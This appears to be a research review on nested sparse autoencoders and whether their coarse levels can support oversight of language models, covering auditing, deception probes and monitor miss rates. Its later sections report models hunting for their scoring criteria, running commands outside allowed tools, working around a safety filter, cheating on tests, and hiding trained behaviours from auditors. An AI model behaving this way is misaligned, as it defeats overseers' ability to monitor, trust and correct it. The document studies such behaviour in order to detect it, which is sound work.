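| Comparison | Model and layer | Training tokens | Widths compared | Active latents | Better reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues, whole dictionary | Gemma-2-2B, 12 | 500 million | 65,536 | 20 to 320 | Separate |
| Bussmann and colleagues, each level | Gemma-2-2B, 12 | not stated | 2,304 to 36,864 | 22 to 32 | Separate |
| Peter and Søgaard, each level | Gemma-2-2B, 2 | 50 million | 16,384 to 65,536 | 64 to 512 at full width | Nested, or about equal |
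| Balagansky and colleagues, each active count | Gemma-2-2B, 12 | 1 billion | 65,536 | 32 to 128 | Nested, or equal |
| Cao and colleagues, whole dictionary | GPT-2 small, 5 | 500 million | 24,576 | 32 to 80 | Nested (Tree SAE) |

The two studies that test width level by level cover different ranges. Peter and Søgaard's coarsest level has 16,384 latents, about seven times the number of coordinates in the activation, and their finest has only four times as many latents as their coarsest. Bussmann and colleagues' coarsest level has 2,304 latents, and their finest has sixteen times as many. Hedging is much worse at 4,096 latents and below, so Peter and Søgaard never tested the widths at which coarse and fine levels should conflict most. Dictionaries that small are also the ones a person could most plausibly read in full.

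Peter and Søgaard also select the strongest latents separately at each level, whereas Bussmann and colleagues make a single selection for all levels. Separate selection should make it easier for the coarse levels to reconstruct activations well.

Short training probably favoured the nested SAEs in Peter and Søgaard's study. They trained on a tenth as many tokens as were used in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment, and their smallest separate SAE did worse than a larger one cut in half. A nested dictionary can beat weak separate SAEs at every level without being good at any level. But longer training doesn't always favour the separate SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues found that longer training closed the gap in prediction loss between nested and separate SAEs at full width. Balagansky and colleagues trained the longest, and their nested SAE still matched or beat the separate ones.

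None of the comparisons on language models reports how much reconstruction error varies between training runs of the same SAE. Without that figure, nobody can say how close a level's error must be to that of a separately trained dictionary to count as matching it. Paulo and Belrose, whom Chanin cites, found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights share only about 30 per cent of their features. So a coarse level and a separate dictionary of the same size may have the same error but largely different features, as two separate dictionaries would.

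## Fidelity to behaviour as a different measure of error

An error in a reconstructed activation changes the model's behaviour only if later layers respond to it. Squared error doesn't account for this, because it weights errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction.

### Measuring the change in the output

Behavioural distortion measures how far the model's output moves when a reconstruction replaces the activation. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to the next token y when its later layers receive the activation x. The distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

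$$d(x,\hat{x})=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid \hat{x})},$$

averaged over many tokens. It is zero when the two outputs are identical and positive otherwise. The increase in prediction loss is slightly different, because it compares each output with the token that actually comes next in the text. A reconstruction can leave the average loss unchanged by helping on some tokens and hurting on others, but such changes can't cancel out in the divergence.

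A small example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 4 in formal text and 0 elsewhere. Its second coordinate is 1 at the end of a sentence and 0 elsewhere, and the four combinations are equally likely. The table compares two dictionaries, each with one atom and no bias, by the chance that the model's next word starts with a capital letter.

| Activation | True activation | Atom (1, 0) only | Atom (0, 1) only |
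|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| (4, 0) | 12% | 12% | 10% |
| (0, 1) | 88% | 10% | 88% |
| (4, 1) | 90% | 12% | 88% |
| Average squared error | 0 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Average divergence (bits) | 0 | 1.18 | 0.0015 |

Both atoms are active on half of the tokens. The atom for formal text has a sixteenth of the other's squared error, but about 800 times its behavioural distortion.

A dictionary with both atoms is exact in either order. Matryoshka training on squared error would put the formal-text atom first, and the result would match the squared error of the best separate dictionary at both levels. But using only the coarse level would make the model miss almost every capital at the start of a sentence.

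Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, examined the direction along which activations vary most before layer 10. At every position except the first, they replaced the component along this direction with its value from other text. The divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any other direction among the top 30. (Very large activations at the first position account for much of the variance, so the direction may be less dominant elsewhere.)

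### Making the output the target

The decoder in No and Weissman's theorem on logarithmic loss predicts the activation rather than the model's output, so the theorem does not solve the problem. In the example, the activation has an entropy of 2 bits, one for each coordinate. Describing either coordinate reduces the logarithmic loss to 1 bit, so both descriptions are optimal, but only the description of the coordinate for sentence endings preserves the model's behaviour. The theorem guarantees that an optimal coarse description can be extended without wasting bits, but it provides no basis for choosing one that preserves behaviour.

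The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, makes the output the target. Let X be the activation, Y a next token drawn from the model's output, and T a description of X. The best description has the largest possible I(Y; T), the information about the output, while I(X; T) stays within a limit λ. If the decoder may answer with any distribution over next tokens, the lowest average divergence it can reach is

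$$I(X;Y)-I(Y;T),$$

so retaining more information about the output is the same as lowering behavioural distortion.

A dictionary has less freedom than this decoder because it has to return an activation for the model's later layers to process. In the example, a free decoder given only whether the text is formal would assign a capital roughly even odds, with a divergence of 0.50 bits. The dictionary with the same information has a divergence of 1.18 bits because it sets the other coordinate to zero on every token.

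Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, study when adding information to the best coarse description can produce the best fine one. As in ordinary refinement, the condition is a Markov chain from X through the fine description to the coarse one. They show that this condition can be met when X and Y are jointly Gaussian vectors, or when Y is a deterministic function of X. It can also be met for two stages when X and Y each have two possible values.

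If X includes all the activations at a layer, then X determines the output of a language model that always picks its most probable token. However, the optimal description in the proof is just the output, erased at random some of the time, so it is as poor a summary as the earlier scheme for logarithmic loss.

For other discrete cases, Charvin and colleagues give a geometric test. Each message leaves the decoder with probabilities for the possible values of X. With three values, these probabilities can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Refinement requires every point for the coarse description to lie inside the shape spanned by the points for the fine one, because blurring the fine description can only average its points. (This is enough to prove refinement if no fine point duplicates a mixture of the others in a way that makes the weights ambiguous.)

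They computed optimal descriptions for randomly chosen distributions with three values each for X and Y. When the fine description had only two distinct messages, its points spanned a line segment. The points moved along slightly curved paths as the rate increased, so the coarse points usually lay just off the segment and the test failed. With a third message, the fine points spanned a triangle, which could often contain the coarse points.

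Because many of these failures looked small, Charvin and colleagues also measured their size. Their "soft" version of refinement uses the unique information,

$$\min I(X;T_1\mid T_2),$$

where T₁ is the coarse description and T₂ the fine one. The minimum is over all ways of relating the two descriptions that leave each one's own relation to X unchanged. It is the information about the activation that the coarse description contains and the fine one lacks, and it is zero when refinement is free.

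In six examples, the largest unique information at any pair of rates was between 0.31 and 2.03 per cent of the total information in the two descriptions. Across all the examples tested, including some with 20 values for X and 10 for Y, it never exceeded 5.4 per cent. It often fell sharply when the fine description gained a new message, so some stopping points are better than others.

Charvin and colleagues leave open how unique information relates to wasted bits. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz, 2017) proves a general formula for achievable rates, which implies that the extra rate at the fine stage never has to exceed the unique information. Nesting therefore wastes very few bits in these examples. This is encouraging, but the examples are tiny compared with a language model, and the earlier caveats about free decoders and dictionary width still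 apply.

### When coarse and fine levels have different aims

An overseer may want the coarse level to preserve the model's behaviour and the full dictionary to reconstruct the activation. This is easy in the capital-letter example, because putting the atom for sentence endings first and the one for formal text second makes each level as good as it can be by its own measure.

Yang and colleagues show that different aims can also make nesting inefficient. In their model, each stage has to retain information about its own target. Refinement still adds no overhead for some simple sources, such as a single Gaussian quantity when the targets are copies of it with different amounts of noise. It does add overhead when the source has two independent parts and each stage's target depends on a different one.

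Suppose the coarse stage must retain half a bit about sentence endings, and the fine stage must retain one bit about formality. A separate fine description needs one bit, but the nested one needs 1.5, because nothing in the coarse message helps with formality. Sending the fine description first avoids such overhead when both stages use the same measure, but it doesn't help here because that description contains nothing about sentence endings.

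Squared error is a less extreme measure for the fine level because it gives every direction some weight. The conflict should mainly affect directions that influence the output but have too little variance to be given an atom in the best full dictionary. Reserving early places for them would make the full dictionary less accurate, though probably not by much if there are few of them.

### Why hedging survives the change of measure

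A behavioural measure changes which errors are important, but it doesn't remove the conflict between small and large dictionaries. For small errors, the divergence is approximately proportional to

$$(x-\hat{x})^{T}F\,(x-\hat{x}),$$

where F is a matrix that describes how sharply the output changes as the activation moves in each direction. (It is called the Fisher information.) This is squared error with different weights. If F were the same for every token, stretching the activation space along some directions and shrinking it along others would turn the problem back into ordinary squared error. The earlier arguments about atoms would then apply in the stretched space.

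In the dog and labrador example, 10 per cent of tokens concern labradors and 30 per cent concern other dogs, as before. The table shows the effect of giving errors along the "labrador" direction different weights relative to errors along the "dog" direction.

| Weight of a "labrador" error | Tilt of the best single atom | Weighted error of the best atom | Weighted error of the pure "dog" atom |
|---|---|---|---|
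| 0.01 | 14° | 0.0007 | 0.001 |
| 1 (squared error) | 17° | 0.070 | 0.100 |
| 9 | 35° | 0.260 | 0.900 |

The best single atom is tilted in every case, so it is still the wrong first atom for a two-atom dictionary. The compromise has almost no effect on behaviour when the model's output hardly depends on the breed, but the conflict is worse than under squared error when the output depends on it a lot. In a real model, F also differs between tokens, so no single stretching of the space would be right for all of them.

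### Training dictionaries on the model's output

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs to match GPT-2 small's output instead of its activations, a method they called end-to-end training. They passed each reconstruction through the rest of the model, measured the divergence from the original output, and adjusted the SAE to reduce it. The language model's own weights stayed fixed, and an L1 penalty kept the latents sparse. Another version also penalised squared error in the activations of all later layers, to discourage the SAE from reaching the right output through unusual computations in those layers.

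They compared three SAEs at layer 6, each with 46,080 latents at the start of training, that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts:

| Training objective | Active latents | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output divergence and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

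The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents as the two end-to-end versions. With equal numbers of active latents, the increase in loss from either end-to-end version was less than 45 per cent of the ordinary SAE's. Giving the ordinary SAE more latents or twice as much training data barely helped. These results are strong evidence that squared error makes an SAE use latents for details that hardly affect the model's output.

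Some of those details come from feature splitting. The ordinary SAE had separate latents for the word "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by". The version that also tracked later layers had latents for "by" or "from" that fired in a wide range of contexts. A behavioural objective may therefore preserve some general latents without a Matryoshka loss. With the same number of active latents, the two SAEs had latent explanations of about equal quality.

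Training on the output alone made the activations in later layers differ much more from the originals than the ordinary SAE did, even though the final predictions were about equally good. Two runs with different random seeds also learned quite different atoms. Many dictionaries can evidently produce nearly the same output, so a low divergence is weak evidence that the atoms are the ones the model uses. Adding the error in later layers to the training loss largely solved both problems. The activations in those layers were about as accurate as with the ordinary SAE, and the atoms were similar across seeds.

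Even this version reconstructed its own layer poorly. Excluding the first position, its outputs averaged only 56 per cent of the length of the true activations, compared with 92 per cent for the ordinary SAE. Much of this shrinkage does little harm because the model rescales activations before using them. End-to-end training also took more than 11 hours for layer 6, compared with under 5 for the ordinary SAE.

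These dictionaries were flat, so they don't show whether nesting loses fidelity under a behavioural measure. But they do change the standard of comparison, because a coarse level might match an SAE trained on squared error and still be much worse than one trained end to end. Bussmann and colleagues' coarse levels already did worse than ordinary SAEs on prediction loss, though the gap was smaller at the wider levels.

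A direct test would be to train a nested dictionary to minimise the sum of the output divergences at every level, then compare each level with an end-to-end SAE of the same size. This would take a lot of compute, because each level's reconstruction needs its own pass through the rest of the model. Sampling one or two levels at random for each batch would reduce the compute needed.

### What the remaining error contains

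If a coarse level damages the model's behaviour, the finer levels can repair the damage only if a dictionary can learn the missing information. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated this for ordinary SAEs by splitting the error on each activation into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't.

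The two parts seem to differ in kind. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error left by a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, 60 of them active. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part had a higher reconstruction error, and its latents were harder to interpret. The size of that part was also harder to predict from the activation, which suggests that it contains fewer features that the original SAE had not yet learned.

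They then tried to shrink the unpredictable part. A slower search for the best latent values on each activation reduced it very slightly, so poor encoding explains little of it. Predicting it from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more. Some of the missing structure may therefore be easier to describe with several layers at once than with more latents at one layer.

It is less clear whether the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error does more damage to the model's behaviour. In a comment on the LessWrong post *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a reader puts the predictable share at about half and raises this question about the post's experiments. The answer matters for nesting because finer levels should be able to recover features that the coarse level has not learned, but may do little about errors that the SAE itself introduces.

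### Choosing a core by its effect on predictions

A cheaper way to bring behaviour into a nested dictionary is to keep training on squared error but use the model's predictions to choose which latents come first. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do this in repeated cycles:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE with a reserved core of latents that contributes to the reconstruction at every level.
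2. Score each latent in the core and the coarsest level by its estimated effect on the model's next-token loss.
3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90 per cent of the total score.
4. Start again with that set as the new core. Copy and freeze the directions that its latents detect, and train everything else from scratch.

The score multiplies a latent's value by the slope of the loss along its atom. If a_j is the value of latent j, d_j is its atom scaled to length 1, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, the score on one token is

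$$|a_j\,(g\cdot d_j)|.$$

This is a quick estimate of how much the loss would change without the latent. A latent's overall score is the 99th percentile of this estimate across tokens, so latents that are sometimes very important tend to score higher than ones that always matter a little.

Martin-Linares and Ling ran seven cycles at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents and 500 million tokens. The cores from the last two cycles shared 197 latents, or 0.3 per cent of the dictionary, which is few enough that a person could realistically study them. As a check, they trained one SAE with this core and another with 197 random directions in its place. During training, the second SAE almost entirely stopped using the random directions, while the first continued to use its core.

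They then trained new SAEs around the 197 latents, with 20 to 640 active latents, and ran the SAEBench tests. The new SAEs matched or improved on ordinary Matryoshka SAEs in several scores. The clearest gains were in absorption and in RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute of an entity can be changed without affecting the others. Automated interpretability scores fell sharply when the fewest latents were active. In the main version, core latents didn't count towards the limit on active latents, which makes the comparison less fair. A version that counted them showed similar trends.

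The core is a promising starting point for a coarse level, but these experiments don't show that it works as one. The core is never trained to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the benchmark scores are for the full dictionary. Only latents in the core or the coarsest level can be selected at the end of a cycle, however much other latents affect the output, so squared error still determines much of the ordering. The core is also sensitive to the settings. Few latents carried over from one cycle to the next with 20 to 80 active latents, and training collapsed with 640.

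The score also has a weakness, because a slope can poorly predict the effect of removing a latent. In the capital-letter example, removing the atom for sentence endings from the activation (0, 1) cuts the chance of a capital from 88 to 10 per cent. If the next word has a capital, the loss rises by 3.1 bits. If the log-odds change steadily along the atom, the slope predicts a rise of only 0.7 bits, because the model was already confident. If the next word has no capital, the score is 5.3 bits, even though removing the latent would improve the prediction.

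These surprising words make up more than 1 per cent of tokens, so they determine the latent's 99th percentile. The method would still identify this latent as important, but mostly because of tokens on which the model was wrong. Martin-Linares and Ling acknowledge that removing each latent and measuring the result would be more direct, but that would take much more computation.

### Whether average divergence is good enough

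Output divergence is a better test than squared error of whether a coarse level retains what the model uses to make predictions. Braun and colleagues combine output divergence with the error in later layers, which is more sensible still for someone who wants to understand the computation behind those predictions.

Divergence also does not depend on what the words mean. If the model gives one word a 90 per cent chance and another 10 per cent, a reconstruction that makes them equally likely has a divergence of 0.53 bits, whether the words are "big" and "large" or "approve" and "refuse". For a particular safety question, measuring the change in the relevant answer directly would be better.

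The result also depends on the test text. A latent that matters only when someone asks the model to write code will seem unimportant when tested on novels. Even with suitable text, an average can hide a large failure on a rare behaviour.

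## What oversight needs from a coarse level

Someone overseeing a model could read the coarse level of a nested dictionary first and turn to the finer levels only where something looks wrong. The case for working this way runs as follows:

1. Nobody can read every latent in a large dictionary.
2. A coarse level is short enough to read.
3. Any behaviour that matters will show at the coarse level.
4. So a clean coarse reading justifies not looking further.

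A coarse level can have very low average error and still be unsuitable for oversight, because dangerous behaviour may be too rare to affect the average.

### Reading a whole dictionary

Suppose a person needs five minutes to look at examples of a latent firing and decide what it means. A level of 2,048 latents then takes about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work, and a dictionary of 65,536 takes nearly three years. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million working latents, which would take 500 years and describe only one layer.

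Software can review far more. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues had Claude write explanations of latents, which a person then compared with the concepts they were looking for. Some newer tools don't use a dictionary. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, from 2026, describes how to train Claude to explain its own activations in words. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task, and the explanations referred to avoiding detection. In that model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic warns that verbal explanations of activations can include invented details, but it treats a concept that recurs across several tokens as solid evidence.

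An overseer therefore has options besides the coarse level. The main advantage of the coarse level is that a person can check it without relying on another model's summary.

### Reading a short level correctly

A month of work is practical for an important model, but the resulting labels may be wrong. People usually name a latent after the text on which it fires most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that this practice creates a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues named one latent after the Golden Gate Bridge, but most of its activations are unrelated to the bridge, and these are usually weak.

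Coarse levels may be especially hard to label because their latents fire so often. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that two common SAE designs produce latents that fire on many tokens and often seem to have no clear meaning. Averaging interpretability scores over all latents hides this problem because rare latents count as much as frequent ones, so they recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires. They also found that an extra penalty on latents active on more than about a tenth of tokens removed most of those latents but made reconstruction slightly worse.

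Coarse levels can still be readable. The coarsest latents that Peter and Søgaard tested were easier to explain than the rest of the dictionary, although those levels had 16,384 latents.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, defends imprecise readings in a comment on the Google DeepMind results, arguing that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. This is a reasonable defence of using a coarse level to decide where to look, but a weaker one of using it to decide where not to look, because a vague label can easily hide an exception.

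### Why rare features come late

Squared error favours common features. Suppose a latent's atom has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Leaving the latent out then adds the square of its value to the error each time it would have fired. If it fires with probability p and has size s when it does, its average contribution is

$$p\,s^2 .$$

A latent that fires on one token in ten at size 1 contributes 0.1. One that fires on one token in ten million at size 3 contributes 9 × 10⁻⁷, about 110,000 times less.

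We can estimate where the rare latent would rank by assuming that contributions follow a power law, as they roughly do in Peter and Søgaard's dictionaries. If the top latent contributes 0.1 and the exponent is 1.15, the latent at rank r contributes 0.1 × r^(−1.15). Setting this equal to the rare latent's contribution gives

$$r=\left(\frac{0.1}{9\times10^{-7}}\right)^{1/1.15}\approx 24{,}000 .$$

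That is far outside a first level of 2,048. The latent would get in if it fired about 17 times as often (once in 580,000 tokens), or if it fired at its current rate but at a size of 12.5 instead of 3.

The estimate is rough, since the exponents that Peter and Søgaard measured give ranks from about 9,400 to 79,000. Contributions also fall faster than the power law among the least important latents, so a very rare latent may rank somewhat earlier than the formula predicts. Matryoshka training doesn't sort latents exactly by contribution, but placing a rare feature early barely reduces its loss.

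In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a similar effect of frequency in one of the first studies of SAEs on a commercial language model. They checked whether their three dictionaries had latents for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each category. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept if the concept's frequency in the text was at least about one divided by the number of working latents. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion working latents before it is likely to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

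For a level of 2,048 latents, the same rule would require a concept to appear about once in 2,000 tokens. The smallest dictionary tested was 500 times as wide, so this is a large extrapolation, but it suggests that the power-law estimate may be too optimistic about coarse levels.

### Whether common latents can reveal a rare behaviour

A rare behaviour may not need its own latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A coarse level might likewise show a rare kind of sabotage as an unusual combination of common latents.

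Some later evidence supports this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the latents of SAEs with about 16,000 to a million latents. Across 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, the SAE's width made relatively little difference. Classifiers worked better when they could use more latents and when more of the SAE's latents were active on each token. Much of the information that a wide dictionary puts in one latent may therefore be available from several latents in a narrower one.

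But those classifiers learned which latents mattered from labelled examples. Without such examples, a person reading a coarse level would have to notice the right combination, and 2,048 latents form about 2.1 million pairs. The narrowest SAE in the study was also eight times as wide as a 2,048-latent level.

Selecting latents by their effect on the model's output, as Martin-Linares and Ling do, could bring some less frequent ones into the coarse level. But their score is the 99th percentile of a latent's effect across tokens, so a latent that fires on fewer than 1 per cent of tokens scores zero and can't be selected, however large its effect. Using the largest effect would fix that, but then a latent's rank could depend on a single odd token. The sample would also have to include the rare behaviour.

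A more promising option is to reserve places in the coarse level for latents related to deception or sabotage, however rarely they fire, much as JPEG 2000 can encode the part of a scan that contains a tumour before the rest. This would make the coarse level much more useful for behaviours that people have anticipated, but would help little with others.

### What a two-stage search misses

Even a behaviour that does have a parent latent in the coarse level can go unnoticed. Suppose that an overseer wants to find cases of deception and looks at the finer latents only when a general deception latent fires. Used on every token, the finer latents would find 90 per cent of cases. If the parent misses 5 per cent of cases at random, the search finds

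0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

of them. If the parent misses 49 per cent, the search finds only

0.90 × 0.51 = 0.459.

These miss rates are only illustrative. They are the absorption scores for a nested and an ordinary SAE on the first-letter test, and the rates for deception could be quite different.

The multiplication also assumes that the two stages miss cases independently. The result changes if the parent tends to miss the same cases as the finer latents, or different ones:

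| Cases the parent misses | Overlap as much as possible | Independent | Overlap as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.85 |
| 49% | 0.51 | 0.459 | 0.41 |

Absorption points towards the last column, because the cases it hides from the parent are ones that a finer latent would have found.

A real episode of deception lasts for many tokens, which helps the parent catch it if the parent's misses are random, but not if the same specific latent fires in the parent's place throughout. The parent has to fire on only one token, so if ten are relevant and it misses each with an independent chance of 49 per cent, it misses all ten less than once in a thousand episodes. But absorption is systematic, as with the "starts with S" latent that failed to fire on the word "short".

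An automated monitor can avoid the problem by checking the fine latents on every token. This requires running the full encoder but no extra human reading. The two-stage search mainly makes sense when human time is the limit.

How much these misses matter depends on the overseer's purpose. An overseer might want to decide what to examine first (triage), detect a behaviour defined in advance, or be confident that a model has no dangerous behaviour at all.

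### Triage in laboratory audits

Triage is the least demanding use of a coarse level. It can miss many cases and raise many false alarms and still be worthwhile if it finds problems sooner than reading transcripts at random would.

Anthropic used SAE latents this way while training Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, cheating on tasks and awareness of being tested. An automated process found latents for each concept by comparing texts that did and didn't involve it, and staff added latents they had noticed in earlier investigations. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded each latent's highest value in each transcript. The system flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1 per cent compared with a reference set.

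This rule produces many false alarms. If 100 latents fired independently, 63 per cent of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed the groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups that remained. Templeton and colleagues had warned in 2024 that knowing about lies is different from telling them.

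The process found some real problems. In one transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to score it. In another, latents for stealthy investigation and bypassing security fired as the model found a way to run commands outside the tools it had been given.

The fact that a latent fired doesn't establish what the model was doing. In one case, the model planned a workaround after a safety filter blocked it from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and latents for secrecy and policy violations fired. But verbal explanations of the activations suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. In a separate case, Anthropic strengthened a latent for unsafe and risky code while the model was searching for login credentials. The model became less likely to continue and more likely to refuse, so the latent was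 not simply a cause of the bad behaviour.

This is the most convincing practical use of SAE latents so far, but it didn't involve reading a coarse level first. The list was short because people selected latents by concept, regardless of their position in the dictionary. Anthropic's description of the method doesn't include the dictionary's width.

Other audits also began with particular concepts or with changes during training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, compares the model's internal representations at different stages of training. It also describes tests in which researchers suppressed representations of being evaluated and measured the model's behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. It concluded from interpretability analyses that the model was aware at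 the time that these actions were transgressive.

### Controlled tests of auditing tools

Laboratory case studies can't show how often a tool misses something, because nobody has a full list of the model's faults. Researchers can get around this by training a fault into a model and asking others to find it. When Marks and colleagues did this in 2025, three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective. Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs for that task, so the result is weaker evidence for dictionaries.

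*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test. It uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive flattery or a preference for Russia's interests, and to resist admitting it. An AI agent questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses at the behaviour. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which had another model write varied passages for the target to continue. SAE latents made little difference overall.

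SAE latents did help with a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With SAE latents, it succeeded in 8, because latents about AI governance led it to ask about policy. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15.

A relevant latent was sometimes not enough. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the known test cases. The SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code.

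Sheshadri and colleagues found that the raw output of such tools was too long and noisy for the agent, so they filtered the SAE's output to keep only tokens where the strongest latents shared a theme. This suggests that auditors need something shorter than a full dictionary. A nested dictionary's coarse level might be a good filter, but they didn't include one in their comparison. It might also remove the specific latents that gave the useful clues.

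### Detecting a known behaviour

Detection is more demanding than triage because the detector has to find most cases without raising many false alarms. An overseer who can define the behaviour can often collect examples of it and train a linear probe directly on the model's activations. The probe needs no dictionary, so detectors built from SAE latents should be compared against it.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE classifiers in conditions that should have favoured them. They used as few as two training examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or deliberately mislabelled some of the data. In the first two conditions, adding SAE classifiers to a set of standard methods and choosing the best on validation data gave no average improvement over choosing from the standard methods alone. With mislabelled data, they compared an SAE classifier with an ordinary probe and again found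 no advantage. SAE classifiers also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data, for example in language.

Smith and colleagues got a similar result for detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on requests that included some jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals, and tested them on different datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Ordinary probes scored above 0.999 on the new data. Single SAE latents did much worse, and classifiers with about 20 latents fitted the training data but generalized less well. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

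The dictionary had lost some of the information that probes use. When Smith and colleagues trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, AUROC on the new data fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the SAE trained further on chats. A coarse level reconstructs less of the activation than the full dictionary, so it will probably lose more of this information. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority.

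Marks disputes what these comparisons show, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not beat an ordinary probe, because a concept such as harmful intent need not depend on only a few of the model's features. Marks sees more value in SAEs when no available data isolates the relevant part of a model's thinking. For example, an overseer might want to know whether a model is giving the answer it believes or the answer it expects a person to believe. These often coincide, so labelled examples may not distinguish them. Another commenter doubts this problem will be common if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

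This is the strongest case for using a dictionary in detection, but the need for labels may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues that probes can work with very few positive examples. SAEs also helped Smith and colleagues check their data. A latent for question marks separated harmless requests from harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this imbalance before training the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults using ordinary probes.

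*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post to the 113-task study, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to practical usefulness. A coarse level that matches a separately trained dictionary's reconstruction error could therefore still be better or worse than that dictionary at detecting a particular behaviour.

Ordinary probes have limits too. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested such a probe on AI agents that falsified information while working with tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8 per cent of the cases when 2 per cent of neutral turns were allowed to raise a false alarm, and only 18.9 per cent when 1 per cent were. An auditor needs these figures for a coarse level as well, because a high AUROC doesn't determine how many cases the level misses at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

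### Assurance that nothing is there

A clean reading reassures an overseer only if a bad behaviour would probably have shown up. If a behaviour appears on one token in ten million, independently each time, an overseer with a perfect detector would have to examine about 30 million tokens for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The figure rises to 35 million with the earlier two-stage recall of 0.855, and to 65 million with a recall of 0.459. More text can make up for a detector's misses if they are random, but it doesn't help if no coarse latent or recognisable combination of coarse latents responds to the behaviour.

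The text also has to include the situation that triggers the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one hidden behaviour in which the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. None of the tools that used the model's activations helped the agent find it. A tool that had the model write the user's messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. Those models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. The SAE tool used 50 general prompts, so finding no sign of the behaviour with it would have been very weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

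Marks suggests that many people supported SAEs because they hoped for "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on a complete and highly accurate account of a model's computation. A coarse level can't provide such an account, since it leaves out most of the dictionary by design. Even a very wide dictionary may be incomplete, as the missing London boroughs show.

A supporter of coarse-first reading could reasonably reply that no single audit can rule out every danger, and that a clean reading only has to reduce the risk. Researchers could test whether it does by planting rare behaviours in models, giving auditors only the coarse level, and counting how many behaviours they find. They could repeat the test with the full dictionary and with ordinary probes. The results would still need some caution, because Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones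 that develop during normal training.
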